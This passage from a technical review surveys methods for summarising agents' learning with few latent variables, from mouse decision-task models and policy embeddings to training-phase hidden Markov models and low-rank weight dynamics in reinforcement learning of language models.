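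The three-strategy model predicted choices with 4.2% higher accuracy than a single fixed strategy, which averaged 78%, and 2.8% higher than the coin-flip model of lapses. It also beat PsyTrack on held-out data for all 37 mice. The two methods did about equally well on simulated data with gradual drift, so the switching model would be unlikely to win clearly if the real weights only drifted. But these mice were already trained, and gradual change may still describe learning better.

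Response times also supported the strategies. The model was fitted without response-time data, yet response times differed between the engaged and disengaged trials in every mouse.

Averages can hide this switching. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues show that a mouse that switches between states can produce the same curve of choice against stimulus strength as one that lapses at random. The maze agents' preference scores are also averages, but these agents can't switch in the same way because their networks have no memory, so nothing carries over from one episode to the next. An agent with memory could have persistent states like a mouse's, and a single score for each object would then average over those states without describing any of them.

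### Goals that change during a journey

The wheel task has two possible responses, but researchers can also study animals that move freely by using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Researchers usually assume that the rewards stay fixed, but a thirsty mouse stops wanting water once it has drunk enough. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) lets the rewards vary over time.

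The data are the paths that animals take. The latents are a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a reward, and a weight for each map at each moment. If $u_k(s)$ is the reward at location $s$ on map $k$, the total reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

As in PsyTrack, the weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ drift at random. The animal is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each move according to the reward it can expect from then on. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

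The mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points for seven hours. Ten were thirsty and had a water port at one dead end. Another ten weren't thirsty and had no water port. For the thirsty mice, two maps were enough, one that rewarded the water port and one that rewarded home. Water had the higher reward when a mouse entered the maze, but home had the higher reward after about six seconds. The other group also had a home map, but their second map rewarded many places in the maze and made home unattractive, so Ashwood, Jha and Pillow call it an "explore" map. In both groups, the method predicted held-out paths much better than two methods with fixed rewards.

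These weights describe changes within a single trip, not over training. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow grouped similar paths before fitting, which left out roughly each mouse's first 25 trips, and they say learning wasn't their focus.

It is also unclear whether the mice's goals changed. A mouse that always plans to drink and then go home would look as though its reward had moved from the port to the nest. The weights depend only on the time since the trip began, and the similar paths probably reached the port at similar times, so time could stand in for whether the mouse had drunk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) addresses part of this problem by letting decisions depend on the animal's history as well as its location. Letting rewards vary also makes them harder to identify, because several rewards may then fit the behaviour at every time step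 instead of just once, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

### Very small recurrent networks

In all these models, researchers decide in advance what the latents mean or how they change. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) learned both from data. A recurrent network keeps internal numbers from one trial to the next. After each trial, it updates them using the last action, its result and the reward, then predicts the next choice. Each unit holds one number, so a two-unit network has two latents.

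They fitted a separate network to each animal in three tasks where the better option changes without warning. In the simplest, reversal learning, one option might pay off 70% of the time and the other 30%, until the two swap. They compared the networks with more than 30 classical models, including many variants of reinforcement learning and ideal Bayesian reasoning.

The networks predicted held-out choices better than every classical model with the same number of latents, in every animal dataset. They needed very few units:

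| Task | Subjects | Best number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 2 |
| Two-stage choice | 4 rats | 2 |
| Two-stage choice with changing rules | 17 mice | 4 |
| Three human tasks | 918 to 1,961 people per task | 5 to 20 |

One to four units were enough for individual animals. People needed more, perhaps partly because the human tasks had more options. Even so, networks with two to four units beat classical models of the same size on the human tasks. Ji-An and colleagues measured accuracy by the probability each model gave to the actual choices, and they say that some of the improvements were modest.

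A network with one or two units has few latent variables but 40 to 80 fitted parameters, compared with two to ten for a classical model. It therefore needs more data, and the networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to outperform classical models. People usually complete 150 to 200 trials, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each person. For one mouse, this method reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

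With so few latents, researchers can plot how each outcome changes them. In the two-unit network fitted to one monkey's choices, the value of an option that was chosen but not rewarded drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in classical models it fades towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

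They also examined an artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning to adapt its choices during a two-stage task. Earlier work had concluded that the agent planned ahead with a model of the task, but in the plots it looked more like a simple Bayesian reasoner that tracks a single belief. Before training had converged, the agent's behaviour didn't resemble any of the known cognitive models, so a summary that suits a fully trained agent may not suit it halfway through training.

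### Tracking and predicting

These models differ in what moves their latents, and this determines what they can forecast:

| Model | What moves the latents | Choices needed from the subject itself |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner | Prediction errors | None, once the saliences are known |
| PsyTrack | Random drift | The whole record |
| GLM-HMM | Random switching | The whole record |
| Time-varying rewards | Random drift | Many paths |
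| Tiny recurrent networks | A learned response to each outcome | Enough to fit the network, then all earlier trials |
| Latent policy gradients | Simulated training | None |

PsyTrack's step sizes measure how fast a weight tends to move but not in which direction, so its best forecast of next week's weights is today's weights, whatever training the experimenter has planned. This is sensible for a measurement tool, because a method that assumed a learning rule could find that rule in the data even if the animal didn't follow it. But it means that PsyTrack can't predict what would have happened under a different training schedule.

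The recurrent networks come closer to prediction because they have learned how a subject responds to each outcome. One could simulate a fitted network on a new schedule by sampling a choice, feeding back the resulting reward, and repeating. The simulation may not match what the real animal would do, even if the network accurately predicts the animal's next choice from its actual history, which is a much easier test.

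Latent policy gradients was given a harder test than Roy and colleagues' rat model. Roy and colleagues hid a tenth of a rat's trials and predicted them from weights fitted to the rest, which included later choices by the same rat. Brown and Young held out entire training pipelines, so their method had no data on the choices of the agents it was predicting.

Individual differences limit any such prediction. The International Brain Laboratory's mice follow a standard training procedure, and their average weights on the left and right patterns separate smoothly, but individual mice's weights take very different paths. A method that uses only the schedule, such as latent policy gradients, would predict the same path for every mouse.

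Tracking should be much easier for artificial agents than for mice. A mouse may learn from any test trial, so researchers can't measure it repeatedly at one moment of its training. They can measure a saved checkpoint repeatedly because its weights stay fixed during testing, so they don't need to assume smooth drift.

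## Latent representations learned from agents' trajectories and weights

Brown and Young knew which features to use because they had designed the objects. For a walking robot or a team of agents, researchers may not know in advance which features matter. A policy embedding is a short vector that represents an agent's policy. A neural network can learn one from the agent's trajectories or weights before anyone has named its dimensions, but researchers then have to work out what those dimensions mean, if anything.

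### The general procedure

The procedure starts with many policies, which may differ in their goals, random seeds or amount of training. An encoder network $f$ compresses the data on each policy into a vector $z$. A decoder network $g$ uses $z$ to predict something that researchers can check, such as the agent's next action or the object it will reach:

$$z_i = f(x_i), \qquad \hat\pi_i(a \mid s) = g(s, z_i)$$

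Here $x_i$ is the data on agent $i$ and $\hat\pi_i$ is the predicted policy. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to reduce prediction errors. All agents share $f$ and $g$, so $z_i$ has to encode whatever distinguishes agent $i$ from the others. Researchers then plot the vectors $z_i$ and look for what neighbouring agents have in common.

The encoder can take either trajectories or weights. Trajectories require no access to the agent's network, but they show only what the agent did in the situations it met. Weights determine the whole policy, but very different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, in a network with one layer of 30 hidden units, one can reorder the units in more than $10^{32}$ ways without changing the agent's actions.

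### Two early embeddings

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to observe agents in small grid worlds and predict their behavior. The network encodes each of an agent's past episodes separately and sums the results into a "character embedding". It combines this embedding with a summary of the current episode to predict the agent's next move, which object it will take and where it will go.

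In one experiment, each agent planned its route perfectly and had its own preferences among four objects. A two-dimensional embedding separated the agents by favourite object, even when the observer had learned only to predict the next move.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning were harder to summarise. Some were blind, some saw the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The observer learned from 120 of these agents and made predictions about 120 others. Two dimensions gave poor predictions. With eight, Rabinowitz and colleagues could find no structure in the embedding, so they added a penalty on the information it carries:

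$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The encoder now produces a distribution over vectors, $q(z \mid x)$, and the training loss penalizes any difference between this distribution and a standard normal. Using a dimension therefore lowers the loss only if it improves prediction by more than it adds to the penalty. Of the eight dimensions, four carried no information, two separated the three kinds of agent, and two separated agents by favourite object.

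The embedding also separated the agents with sight but no memory into two clusters, a division Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known about. They compared the observer's predictions for the cluster centres and found that one group explored clockwise and the other anticlockwise, so the agents had learned the two classic rules for getting through a maze by following a wall.

In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) encoded weights instead. They trained 74,000 small networks to play Cart-Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. Their encoder compressed each network's 212 weights into 32 numbers, and they trained a decoder to reproduce the weights from those numbers.

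They explored the space by moving in a straight line from one agent's vector to another's, so the results don't show what any single dimension does. Survival time often rose steadily from a worse agent to a better one, and kept rising for a while beyond the better one. But in many other cases, the networks in between were far worse or far better than those at both ends, so the space has no direction that reliably corresponds to skill.

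The method also scaled badly. Chang and colleagues tried it on 10,000 image classifiers with 21,840 weights each, all more than 95% accurate. None of the networks they sampled from the decoder exceeded 30% accuracy. Weights are hard to reconstruct because small errors can ruin a network's behaviour, and training penalises the decoder for producing different weights even when they would behave identically.

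### Teams of agents and changes during training

An embedding can also follow agents through training. In 2022, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, in *Beyond Rewards*, developed a method that gives a team of agents one joint latent, $z_\omega$, for their collective behaviour and gives each agent a local latent, $z^i$, for its own part. It needs only recorded trajectories $\tau$, without rewards or access to the agents' networks. Training maximises

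$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i)\Big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{KL}\big(q(z^i \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z^i \mid z_\omega)\big) + D_{KL}\big(q(z_\omega \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the model for predicting each agent's actions from its local latent. The second keeps the local latents close to what the joint latent predicts. The third keeps the joint latents close to a mixture of bell curves, which encourages them to form clusters.

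One test was a game for two agents with two circular regions, A and B. Both agents earn a reward when each is inside a region and at least one is in A, and otherwise they earn nothing. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents and found three main joint clusters, one for each rewarded combination (A and A, A and B, B and A). Each agent had learned to visit either region in some runs, so analyzing the agents separately would have suggested four combinations.

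To find changes in behaviour, they saved trajectories at regular intervals during training and encoded each one. A training run becomes a path through the latent space, and a change in behaviour appears as a jump from one cluster to another. In one run, the pair settled on a joint behaviour and kept it, while in another the pair repeatedly flipped between two joint clusters. The local latents showed that agent 0 was consistent while agent 1 kept changing its preference.

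Agent 0 was presumably staying in A, since A is the only region where its partner can earn a reward in either circle. Both combinations give the same reward, so the switches would not have been visible in the reward curve. The encoder also handles each trajectory separately, which avoids the smoothing that can make PsyTrack's date for a change too early. The saving interval limits how precisely a change can be dated, and a person must still look at the plot and decide what counts as a change.

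In this game and a similar one with three agents and three hills, the two-level model predicted actions with much lower error than a version with only a joint latent (2.4 vs. 5.0 in the first game and 1.3 vs. 6.9 in the second). The two versions' clusters were about equally tight, so the second level mainly improved the predictions.

The joint latent leaves out much of the information in the trajectories. Omidshafiei and colleagues divided the three-agent trajectories into five classes by how far apart the agents finished, then trained a small network to identify the class from the joint latent alone. Its accuracy was 54%, compared with 61% for five classes of total reward. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the classes were equally common.

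The best check on the clusters used OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. OpenAI had released policies from different stages of training, with human labels such as "fort building" and "ramp use". Omidshafiei and colleagues mixed trajectories from four of these policies and trained their model without the labels, and the resulting clusters matched the labels well. This is better evidence than naming clusters after looking at them, because the labels already existed. But the four policies came from distinct stages of training, so they were probably easier to separate than neighbouring checkpoints would be.

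### A learning history as regions and time windows

*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2022) summarises an agent's whole learning history without giving each policy a vector. It divides the agent's possible states into boxes, called abstract states, and training into time windows. For each window, a table gives the share of the agent's steps that went from each box to each other box.

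Their algorithm chooses the divisions that make the tables for each period differ as much as possible. It measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), the average amount of information a single step gives about the period it came from. Suppose an agent spends the first half of training below a wall and the second half above it. If one box covers both sides, the two tables are identical and the JSD is zero. If the algorithm splits the box at the wall, any step is enough to tell which half of training it came from, and the JSD is one bit.

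More boxes and windows never lower the JSD, so the objective charges for them. With $m$ boxes and $n$ windows, the algorithm maximises

$$\text{JSD} - \alpha(m-1) - \beta(n-1)$$

It first splits the boxes one at a time, always making the most informative split, until no split gains more than $\alpha$. It then splits the training period in the same way until no split gains more than $\beta$.

Bewley and colleagues applied this to an agent that learned to cross a maze over 750 episodes. The result had 12 boxes and 10 windows. Two of the first three splits fell exactly on the maze's walls, although the algorithm's only information about the walls came from the agent's movements. The tables also showed a temporary problem in the sixth window, when the agent often got stuck below the upper wall.

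In the lunar lander experiment, the agent followed a random policy for 250 episodes, then learned for another 250. The algorithm divided the run into six windows and correctly placed every boundary after learning began. The tables showed that the agent first drifted left while tilted too far, later drifted more slowly, briefly stopped approaching from the left, and finally landed.

This summary is easy to read because its boxes are defined by ranges of quantities that people already understand, such as height and horizontal speed. The observations of an agent that sees only pixels would not include such quantities. The summary is also large, since twelve boxes give a table of 144 entries for each window, or 1,440 entries over the maze agent's training, although many are close to zero. The window boundaries depend on $\beta$, and the algorithm will draw a sharp boundary even through a gradual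 change.

### Compressing policies by matching their actions

More recent work encodes weights again but trains the decoder to reproduce behaviour. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, generated thousands of policies with random weights and kept those whose actions were most unusual. Their encoder turns a policy's weights $\theta_i$ into a short vector, and the decoder turns the vector into new weights $\hat\theta_i$. Training minimises the difference between the actions of the two networks over $N$ policies and $M$ sampled states:

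$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert \pi_{\theta_i}(s_j) - \pi_{\hat\theta_i}(s_j)\big\rVert^2$$

The decoder can therefore output any weights that produce the right actions, so reordered units are no longer a problem. Earlier methods that reproduced the weights themselves compressed policies by a factor of at most 19, whereas Tenedini and colleagues compressed networks of 121,801 weights into a single number. That number excludes the decoder's weights, about 3.2 million based on the reported layer sizes, but all the policies share one decoder.

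They used one to three latent dimensions for Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and one to eight for Reacher, a robot arm with two joints. They used 5, 8 or 16 for HalfCheetah and for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To judge each latent space, they decoded many points from it and compared the best resulting policy with the best in the training data. A recovery of 1 means the two policies performed equally well.

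With the largest Mountain Car networks, one dimension was enough for a recovery of about 1 on the standard task. On a task that rewards height, which few of the training policies did well, even three dimensions recovered only 0.57 to 0.87. HalfCheetah needed more dimensions for its harder tasks:

| HalfCheetah task | 5 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run forward | 1.63 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
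| Run backward | 1.27 | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| Front flip | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| Back flip | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.23 |

Recovery is a weak measure of fidelity because it depends only on the best policy in the space. A one-dimensional space is a curve through the set of possible policies, and it scores 1 if a single good policy lies on that curve, even if the decoder misrepresents most other policies.

Tenedini and colleagues say their results support the idea that the number of dimensions a latent space needs depends on the environment and not on the size of the network. HalfCheetah needed more dimensions, which fits this idea. But in Mountain Car, larger networks produced more complicated latent spaces, so network size seems to matter too.

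### Why matching actions failed in harder tasks

*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, reports that searching the action-matched space for good hopping policies in Hopper gave poor results. The earlier paper had reported recoveries above 1 in Hopper, but a high recovery can still mean a poor policy if the best training policy is bad. Those estimates were also very uncertain. The recovery for jumping with five dimensions was 3.83, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 9.32.

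The main problem is that small errors accumulate. A copy of a policy with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would get through a 50-step Reacher episode 61% of the time, but a 1,000-step Hopper episode only about once in 23,000 attempts. In both cases, the copy's actions could differ only slightly from the original's on average. A car in Mountain Car can recover from a bad push, but a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls.

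The choice of states probably made this worse. Tenedini and colleagues sampled the robots' states uniformly from a box of possible values. Hopper's state has 11 dimensions, so most points in the box are likely to be postures and speeds that the robot never reaches. The loss weights errors in these states as heavily as errors in the middle of a hop.

Selecting the training policies by their actions caused a separate problem, because it often discarded the rare policies that performed well and left the decoder without examples of their behaviour to learn from.

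Matching actions can also be too strict. Chang and colleagues found that good Cart-Pole networks differed more from one another in which way they pushed than bad networks did. Pushing left, right, left, right can balance a pole as well as pushing right, left, right, left, but an action-matching loss treats these as opposite policies.

Fraschini and colleagues therefore compare the states that policies visit. A policy's state occupancy, $d$, is the share of time it spends in each state. Their method averages the occupancies over a group of policies and minimises the difference between the original group and the decoded one:

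$$\min_{f,g}\; D_{KL}\big(d_{\text{original}}\,\|\,d_{\text{decoded}}\big)$$

Running every decoded policy in the simulator would be slow, so they reused recorded trajectories. They weighted each trajectory by how much more likely the decoded policies were to produce it than the original policies were. The physics of the environment affects both probabilities equally and cancels out, so the weights depend only on the policies' action probabilities. They also changed the selection step to favour policies that visit many states, or states that other policies rarely visit, and kept the top 5% of 50,000 policies.

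To see which change mattered, they mapped Hopper policies in two dimensions with each combination of the old and new steps:

| | Action-matching loss | Occupancy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by actions | No clear structure, mostly poor policies | Smoother map, few good policies |
| Selection by states visited | Good policies, scattered | Good policies, grouped together |

The comparison relies on judging the maps by eye, but the performance results are consistent with it. With up to eight dimensions, the new method did about as well as the old one in Mountain Car and Reacher. In Hopper, it found policies competitive with those from standard reinforcement learning algorithms and, for hopping backwards, better than any in its training data.

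The new objective compares groups of policies, so a decoder that swapped two policies within a group would still get a perfect score, even though each vector would then describe the wrong agent. Training on random groups of five discourages this, because any two policies are seldom in the same group. But the main results again concern the best policies in the space, so they don't show how faithfully a vector represents the agent it came from.

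### Interpretable or only compact?

An embedding with few dimensions isn't necessarily interpretable. In the policy-compression work, the individual axes have no fixed meaning because, as with the ten latents in the maze model, one could rotate them and adjust the networks to match. Any meaning has to come from the policies' positions relative to one another.

In all of this work, people supply the labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues could name their dimensions because they already knew each agent's type and favourite object. Bewley and colleagues wrote a key to their lunar lander's boxes. The policy-compression papers colour their maps by reward, which shows where the good policies are. Colouring by a specific reward, such as one for turning an arm clockwise, can be informative, but it reveals nothing about behaviour that nobody wrote a reward for.

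Building the latent into the agent from the start doesn't solve the labelling problem either. In *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, Derek and Isola trained one network to act differently depending on three extra input numbers. Changing these numbers changes what the agent does, whereas an embedding learned afterwards might only correlate with behaviour. But the three numbers had no labels, and Derek and Isola learned what they did by changing the environment and seeing which settings let the agent survive. When food became slow to grow back, they found a setting that made the agent wait until it was nearly starving before it ate. Other settings made the agent move up when its health was high and down when its health was low, a behaviour few people would have thought to include in a list of traits.

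The wall-following agents are the best evidence that a learned embedding can reveal something new. Scores fitted to choices between objects could not have revealed the two groups, because both groups could favour the same object. Still, the embedding only sorted the agents, and a person had to compare the predictions to find out how the groups differed. A stronger test of interpretability would be to give people an agent's position on a labelled map and ask them to predict its behaviour in a new situation. If they did no better than people who knew only the average behaviour of all the agents, the map would be compact but not interpretable.

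Embeddings also lack a map from training to latents, so an agent has to be trained before the encoder can produce its vector. Researchers could train a second model to predict the vector from the training plan, but the encoder would have to stay fixed, because refitting it could rotate the axes and make old and new vectors impossible to compare directly.

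## Compact descriptions of the training run itself

A few numbers can also describe a training run instead of the agent it produces. They might indicate which phase the run has reached, or how far the weights have moved in some direction. Unlike a preference score or a policy embedding, such a number has no direct link to what the agent does, so researchers have to test the agent at different points in training to learn how the number relates to its behavior.

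### Phases of training

Networks trained the same way but with different random seeds can take very different amounts of time to learn. To find out why, Hu, Chen and colleagues used a hidden Markov model in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023). Other researchers had fitted the same kind of model to the choices of mice.

For each task, Hu and colleagues trained a network with 40 seeds and computed 14 metrics at every checkpoint, such as the overall size, mean and variance of the weights. Their hidden Markov model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states, each with its own typical values of the metrics. They chose the number of states by holding out a fifth of the runs and using a criterion that rewards good predictions and penalises extra parameters.

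One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Networks first memorise the training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Every run began in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went straight from 1 to 3, while slower ones passed through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. The size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route, compared with 0.59 on the way to state 2 and 2.08 on the way to state 5.

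Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and if more time in it goes with slower convergence. They found detours by predicting each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints in each state. In this table, R² is the share of the variation in convergence time that the states explain:

| Task | Do runs take different routes? | R² |
|---|---|---|
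| Modular addition | Yes | 0.977 |
| Finding 3 relevant bits among 40 | Yes | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 images, unstable network | Yes | 0.905 |
| Modular addition, stabilised network | No | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-100 images | No | 0.094 |
| MNIST digits | No | 0.049 |

Hu and colleagues point out that the regression uses the whole run, so these aren't forecasts. Part of the fit may also follow from arithmetic. If all runs are equally long and the loss is low in state 3, a run that converges late must have spent more of its time in other states.

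The routes depend on the training setup as well as the task. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation to the addition network and used smaller batches, it converged about 30 times faster and every seed followed the same route. Removing similar stabilising features from the image network made its runs follow different routes.

The states have no behavioural meaning of their own because the metrics are computed only from the weights. One CoinRun agent might fetch coins and another might run to the right, but if their weights had the same size and spread, the model would put them in the same state. Hu and colleagues suggest using the regression to relate states to other outcomes, such as gender bias. This could connect the states with behaviour, but only for outcomes that someone measures.

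A later application of the method illustrates the problem. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained language models on 300 billion fragments of text and varied only the order of the text, which was either random or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. They then fitted one hidden Markov model with five states to 14 metrics from the runs of their smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. They took the number of states from earlier work on the same family of models.

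All four orders produced the same sequence of phases and differed mainly in how long the model spent in each, though fixing the number of states at five leaves little room for a new phase to appear. Runs that pass through the same phases can still learn different things. Averaged over models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of *wh*-question by about 9 percentage points compared with the random order. Sorting by frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points.

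### One direction per weight matrix

Other researchers summarise how the weights themselves change. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each weight matrix before training from the same matrix afterwards. They then applied singular value decomposition, which writes the difference $\Delta W$ as a sum of simple parts:

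$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each part responds to one direction in the matrix's input, $v_i$, and adds to one direction in its output, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the part's strength. Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest part, called the rank-1 component, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the original matrix. They did this for every matrix, then tested the resulting model on reasoning problems.

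On average, it kept 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gains from training, but they measure one model's accuracy divided by the other's, which gives a higher figure than the share of the gains. For example, *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 73.9% to 88.5% on a set of math problems, so the untrained model already had 84% of the final accuracy. A model with 99.17% of the final accuracy would have about 95% of the gain, which is still a striking result.

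Keeping one component per matrix still takes far more than one number per model. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the component takes about 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A model with 250 such matrices would need two million numbers, whereas the maze model uses ten latents per agent. The components also lack readable meanings.

Cai and colleagues had the rank-1 model write the first 20 tokens of a solution, about one sentence, and the original model write the rest. With this opening, the original model approached the trained model's performance. The components seem to change how the model starts a solution, and the original model already had much of the ability to finish it.

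### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

The same procedure failed for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate written solutions. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the rank-1 version kept 100% of the trained model's accuracy after reinforcement learning but only 2.5% after supervised fine-tuning. It kept 62% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

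The 2.5% figure is suspiciously low. The supervised model also started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which can solve most such problems without further training. If the figure is a ratio of accuracies, adding the first component must have badly damaged the model. The scaling step may have caused this. The first component made up 7.7% of the size of the supervised update, so restoring the full size multiplies it by about 13. After reinforcement learning, it made up 19.3%, so the multiplier is about 5, and the whole update was roughly a thousand times smaller than the supervised one. The contrast therefore doesn't show how much of the supervised gain lies in the first component. Comparing the methods at each one's best scale would be fairer.

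### Is the path a straight line?

Cai and colleagues also argue that the strongest component changes almost linearly during training. For each matrix, they took the vector $u_1$ at every checkpoint and used it to predict the model's accuracy. Their method, partial least squares, finds one weighted sum of the vector's entries that varies with accuracy and fits a straight line relating the two. The average R² was 0.914.

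This result can't support the claim, because each vector has far more entries than there are checkpoints, and R² was computed on the same checkpoints used for the fit. Suppose there were 20 checkpoints and each vector held 4,000 random numbers. Partial least squares weights each entry by how closely it varies with accuracy, so the weights are a sum of the 20 vectors, each multiplied by its checkpoint's accuracy minus the average. Random vectors this long are nearly perpendicular, so when we apply the weights to one checkpoint's vector, the other checkpoints contribute almost nothing, and the result depends almost entirely on that checkpoint's own accuracy. R² would be about 0.995, although the vectors contain no information about accuracy. With 200 checkpoints it would still be about 0.95.

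Even a real linear relationship with accuracy wouldn't mean a constant speed through training, since accuracy usually levels off. Cai and colleagues' forecasts are more informative. From the first 40% of training, they predicted components that gave average scores of 53.3%, 49.4% and 48.5% for three algorithms, compared with 53.4%, 51.5% and 50.8% after full training. However, the method takes the final accuracy as its target, so using it seems to require knowing that accuracy in advance.

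Wei and colleagues avoid the problem of too many predictors by describing each matrix's movement with a single number at each step. They saved a checkpoint at each of 500 training steps, found one direction per matrix for the whole path, and measured how far the weights had moved along it. A straight line fitted this distance with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

But R² can mislead here too. If weights took random steps in thousands of dimensions, with no preferred direction, the main component of their path would rise like the first quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of about 0.96. That component would also account for about 84% of the variation in the top five components. The figure is 81.4% in the example that Wei and colleagues plot.

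Prediction is a better test, because nobody could forecast a random path from its beginning. Wei and colleagues fitted the directions and lines to the first 75 steps, extended the lines, and tested the resulting models on mathematics problems:

| Model | Before training | Trained for 500 steps | Predicted, step 500 | Predicted, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
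| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 50.4% |

The forecasts for step 500 are impressive and suggest that training keeps moving in a useful direction, but linear extrapolation fails if taken too far. Observing 125 steps instead of 75 raised the largest model's score at step 1,000 to 85.6% but lowered the middle model's to 50.9%, so one has to find the best number of steps to observe by trial. Matching scores also don't show that the predicted model gives the same answers as the trained one.

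*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate line to each weight's values during training. Over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. A random walk has an average R² of about 0.44, so this is better evidence of steady movement. For supervised fine-tuning, R² was typically around 0.4, about the same as for a random walk.

They attribute the difference to noise. A reward for the final answer gives little information about which words helped, so the model learns mainly from patterns that occur in many successful solutions. These patterns push the weights in a steady direction. Adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised the median R² from 0.426 to 0.582, which supports this explanation, though too much noise lowered R² again.

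Wang and colleagues also tracked the log-probabilities of individual words in fixed pieces of reasoning, which is closer to measuring behaviour. These log-probabilities changed almost linearly too. For example, "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely.

The strongest challenge comes from *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They fitted lines to the rank-1 components of the first 10 checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, R² was below zero, meaning the line predicted the later values less accurately than the average of those values would have. They therefore use a small neural network to predict a curved path.

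These results are compatible if the path is fairly straight over hundreds of steps but irregular over a few checkpoints. Over so few checkpoints, the steady movement is small compared with the noise, and even a slight offset can make R² negative. Curved forecasts can also fail. When Wei and colleagues replaced the straight line with a cubic, accuracy at step 500 fell from 71.6% to 0.1%. A neural network reached 72.1%, about the same as the line.

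### What the main direction leaves out

Nearly all of these tests measure reasoning, mostly in mathematics. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested rank-1 models on other abilities. In four models trained with verifiable rewards, keeping only the scaled first component lowered scores on a safety benchmark by about 4 points and on general knowledge by about 3. Instruction-following got worse in three of the four.

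Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components preserve these other abilities, but their figures suggest a slightly different explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, presumably the starting point for one of the four models, scored 78.3% on safety, compared with 77.4% for the fully trained model and 73.2% for the rank-1 version. Since the starting model did well without any of the components, the scaled-up first component probably lowered the score, and the others offset its effect in the full update.

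In either case, the rank-1 model is a poor guide to how the trained model behaves outside mathematics. The rank-1 versions of these four models scored lower on safety than the full models. For a fifth model, whose training also included supervised fine-tuning, the rank-1 version scored much higher on safety than the full model, at 66.1% compared with 45.2%.

### An exact description of a simple learner

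In some simplified models, a few numbers describe learning exactly. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, study an agent that makes $T$ left-or-right decisions in each episode. Before each decision, it receives an observation $x$, a list of $D$ random numbers, and chooses according to the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is its list of weights. The correct decision is the sign of $w^* \cdot x$, where $w^*$ is a second list of weights that the agent never sees. In the basic version, the agent gets a reward only if all $T$ decisions are correct.

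Two numbers, called order parameters, are enough to follow its progress:

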